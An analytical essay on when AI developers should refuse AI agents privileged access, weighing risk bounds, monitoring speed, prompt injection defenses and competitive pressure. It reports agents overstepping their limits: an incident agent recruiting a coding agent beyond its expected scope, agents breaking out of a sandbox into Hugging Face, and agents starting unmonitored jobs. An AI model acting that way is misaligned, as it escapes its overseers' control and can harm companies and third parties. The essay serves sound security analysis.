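Suppose an agent is worth $2 million a year to a company. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the worst it could do would cost $10 million, the access is worth granting as long as the yearly chance of that loss is below

2 million / 10 million = 20%.

If the worst case would cost $10 billion, perhaps because a rival could steal the company's best model, the yearly chance of it has to be below one in 5,000. The company would need about 15,000 years of similar work without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance was that low.

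The premise about bounds is therefore sound as a practical rule. A company can often show that an agent is unlikely to cause a modest loss, but testing can't make it confident that the agent won't cause a rare, enormous one. The rule supports deploying agents without the dangerous privileges, because removing them lowers the worst possible loss and makes ordinary testing informative again.

### Whether useful access has a bound

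Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to help with security incidents. It could read production logs that contained no personal data, post in Slack and draft a report afterward. The worst outcome his team could think of was that the agent would post mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel.

In November 2025, Anthropic moved this agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible person arrived. It then used Slack to ask a different agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

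Clinton concludes that the controls worked, and the review did hold, but his team's worst case hadn't included code changes. The agent could now achieve more with the same permissions because it had thought of asking another agent with different ones. To calculate a reliable bound, a security team has to include every account the agent can message, and recalculate it whenever the model changes.

OpenAI's package store is a more serious example of the same mistake. The containers' permissions looked narrow but gave them a route to the internet. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, criticizes OpenAI for a design that "treated the sandbox boundary as reliable" while the company was pushing models to defeat obstacles.

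However, much useful work needs far less access. In July 2026, an internal agent system wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic. Clinton says the company can run it safely because the agents work only in temporary virtual machines, separate from Anthropic's production keys and accounts, and a person reviews the code before it merges. This limits what the agents can do directly, but limiting what their code can do after it merges depends on human review, which Anthropic elsewhere calls a bottleneck.

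The claim that useful access has no known bound is therefore mostly right about repairing live systems and administering clusters, but mostly wrong about drafting code. It supports refusing agents particular privileges, but gives a company little reason to stop using them altogether.

### Whether anyone can vouch for an agent

Companies can test a model in ways they could never test an employee, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in actual use. There is stronger evidence that text can steer an agent, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

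One rule from a discussion on X would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If an agent repairing a cluster read documentation that any stranger could have edited, it would then have only a stranger's rights on that cluster. The Record reports that one proposed solution would, as its author admitted, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The Frontier Model Forum describes a less drastic technical defense called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program before untrusted data can influence it. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the security rules, so planted text can't silently change the commands. CaMeL probably suits tasks with predictable steps better than debugging, where each step depends on what the agent has just read.

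It can also be hard to tell which content is untrusted. Clinton defines untrusted content as anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. His team decided that its incident agent read none, because the logs and Slack messages were internal. But logs often contain text that outsiders have sent, and Slack isn't always safe either, as Anthropic's staff recognized after their phishing exercise.

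Clinton also writes that agent-specific risk is "near zero" for an agent that reads nothing untrusted. Four days after he published this, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which its agents had carried out without any outsider planting instructions. Elsewhere in the article, Clinton recognizes that an agent can overstep without such instructions, and he compares an agent that drifts from its users' intent to an insider attack.

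This premise supports reducing an agent's privileges whenever it reads outside text. It also supports making a new model wait for access that its predecessor already had.

### Whether people can react in time

Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. He is right that this is far too slow for agents, but the figure covers insider incidents in general, so it is weak evidence of how fast an AI developer could stop an agent it was already monitoring.

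The May guidance warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitor's coverage. Better evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI's responders took hours to begin stopping the July tests, and METR found that some agents could start jobs that nobody was monitoring. At Anthropic, the mandatory review limited what happened, and Clinton's team used the monitoring logs afterward to work out why the incident agent had recruited a colleague.

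The premise is too general because harmful actions take different amounts of time. A company could probably recover from an hour of needless job restarts, but an agent can send out a signing key in less than a second.

Developers can also improve their monitoring, though not the basic design of language models. The premise therefore mainly supports refusing access until the company meets stated conditions. Forrester lists similar conditions to meet before testing highly capable models: a threat model, independent tests of the containment, controls on outgoing traffic, criteria for stopping, a named person responsible for incidents, a procedure for notifying outsiders and a plan for keeping evidence.

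The full argument is strongest where the possible harm is enormous, the agent is hard to vouch for and nobody could react in time. Copying finished model weights, replacing signing keys and switching off monitors all meet these conditions, and agents rarely need to do any of them. A security team can reasonably refuse these privileges permanently, and it has a good case for refusing access for live debugging until monitoring is fast and complete enough. The argument doesn't justify banning agents that draft code on an isolated machine.

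### Human engineers also have unbounded access

The most obvious objection is that the company already employs some engineers who could ruin it. This is a fair criticism of the rule about bounds, which no company fully applies to its staff.

An agent that works alongside engineers with privileged access adds its own risk without reducing theirs. Some of the company's reasons for trusting engineers, such as their independence from one another and what they stand to lose, also don't transfer easily to agents. A security team that is uncomfortable giving engineers access it refuses to agents could reduce the engineers' access too.

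Responsibility is also clearer when a person has the access instead of an agent. Clinton distinguishes agents that have their own account for a single job from agents that act for an employee who is watching. He worries most about the cases in between, where an agent uses an employee's authority in systems the employee isn't watching. If something goes wrong, the employee may not know what happened, and nobody else may feel responsible. A company could reasonably refuse this arrangement even for an employee it trusts with access of their own.

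### Staff may use agents anyway

Clinton's main objection to refusing agents privileged access is that employees will connect them without permission. The security team then has no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. He blames slow approval for most of this unofficial use. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, especially at a company where many employees build agents.

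The objection applies mostly to refusals enforced only by written policy. Engineers can ignore a policy by letting an agent use their own login, but they can't give it permissions they don't have. If the weight storage requires approval from two people, each with a physical key, an unofficial agent on someone's laptop can't open it.

Offering a good alternative also helps. An engineer who gets a useful log-reading agent the day they ask for it has much less reason to set one up in secret than an engineer who is refused outright. At Anthropic, compliance staff who weren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform, where the security team could see them.

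If a company can't tell whether an engineer or an agent is using a login, unofficial use of agents is a serious danger. But the company would also struggle to supervise an approved agent on that login, so the same problem is also a reason to delay giving agents access until the company can tell the two apart.

### Narrow access may be enough

Some people think agents can provide most of their benefit with a small part of the requested access. If they are right, the security team can refuse the rest without losing much of that benefit. That would be a reason to deploy agents without the requested privileges rather than ban their deployment.

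Anthropic's coding agents are good evidence for it, but monitoring runs and fixing live systems are harder to do from an isolated machine.

Companies can redesign a task so that it requires fewer permissions. For example, if an agent has to find out why several jobs on a cluster are failing, a small program could collect the jobs' settings, remove any keys and give the agent the rest in a single file. The agent could then compare the settings and look for a common cause without any access to the cluster. Writing the program takes engineering time, and its author has to guess which settings will matter, so an unusual fault might still require a person to investigate or the agent to be given temporary access.

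### AI could make computer security easier

Refusing agents access also has a security downside, because agents can help defenders. Hugging Face's responders used an AI model to analyze the July attack in hours instead of days, according to Forrester. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC also expect AI to help harden systems and detect threats, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

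Some AI safety researchers make a more ambitious argument. Security teams know many good policies that they can't afford because those policies need too much human attention. If AI makes that attention cheap, even theft by skilled insiders might become much harder. They suggest four uses:

- A model reads every command an employee types, blocks the most suspicious ones and marks others for later review.
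- A model does dangerous administrative work itself, so employees can ask for a task in plain English but no longer have the permissions to do it.
- A model writes and debugs very detailed permission rules. Tools for such rules have existed for years, but few companies use the strictest ones because they are so tedious to set up.
- A model investigates every odd event, including the many that staff never have time to look into.

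Critics reply that this argument assumes away the hardest part of the problem, which is that the models doing this work might be trying to undermine it. An attacker who took control of the monitoring model could use it to delete evidence, fake records or accuse the employee who noticed. A model that was trustworthy at first could still be fooled by a message from an insider who knew how it worked. It is also much harder for a company to check a new security system for undiscovered holes than to check whether a new model is smarter than the last one.

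There are more ordinary obstacles too. Many organizations don't keep complete logs because of the volume, and a model can't review unrecorded activity. Employees resist changes that add steps to their work.

These objections don't apply equally to the four uses. A model that reads commands and raises alerts doesn't need permission to run anything, and a weaker model that the company trusts more might be good enough. A model that drafts permission rules can leave the approval to a person. But moving dangerous permissions from employees to a model removes one insider risk by creating the unbounded agent account that the argument for refusal warns about. This might still be an improvement if the model could perform only listed operations and a person had to approve the most dangerous ones.

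Agents can therefore do much of the most promising defensive work with permission only to read and report. Even that access is sensitive because a monitor may see secrets, so it shouldn't be able to send data outside the company. The Australian Signals Directorate also warned in July that an agent's combination of autonomy, tools and operational privileges can enable further attacks. This risk applies to defensive agents too.

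### A refusal may not survive competition

A developer that refuses its agents broad access may fall behind one that grants it, and its best researchers may leave if security rules slow them down. The developer would then eventually overrule its security team, however good the team's reasons were. METR's findings suggest this has already happened to some extent.

David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. He recalls that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without fixing the problem. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

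But companies do sometimes accept delays for security. OpenAI paused some training after the July break-in, and Anthropic had put security work ahead of research even before the summer's incidents became public. A refusal is easiest to defend right after an incident, when everyone can see what it would have prevented. A team that has already written down its conditions can use that moment to get them accepted and enforced.

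The team can cite official advice, but that advice doesn't bind the company's competitors. Legal limits could bind them if they applied to every leading developer.

Refusals may still be right even if they won't last, but a security team should choose them carefully because it can't win every argument with researchers in a hurry. Denying agents access to live training jobs hinders a developer's work every day, so the pressure to reverse the decision will keep growing. Refusing to let agents copy finished weights should be easier to maintain, because they almost never need to. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their two-person rules for access to weights while competing hard in everything else.
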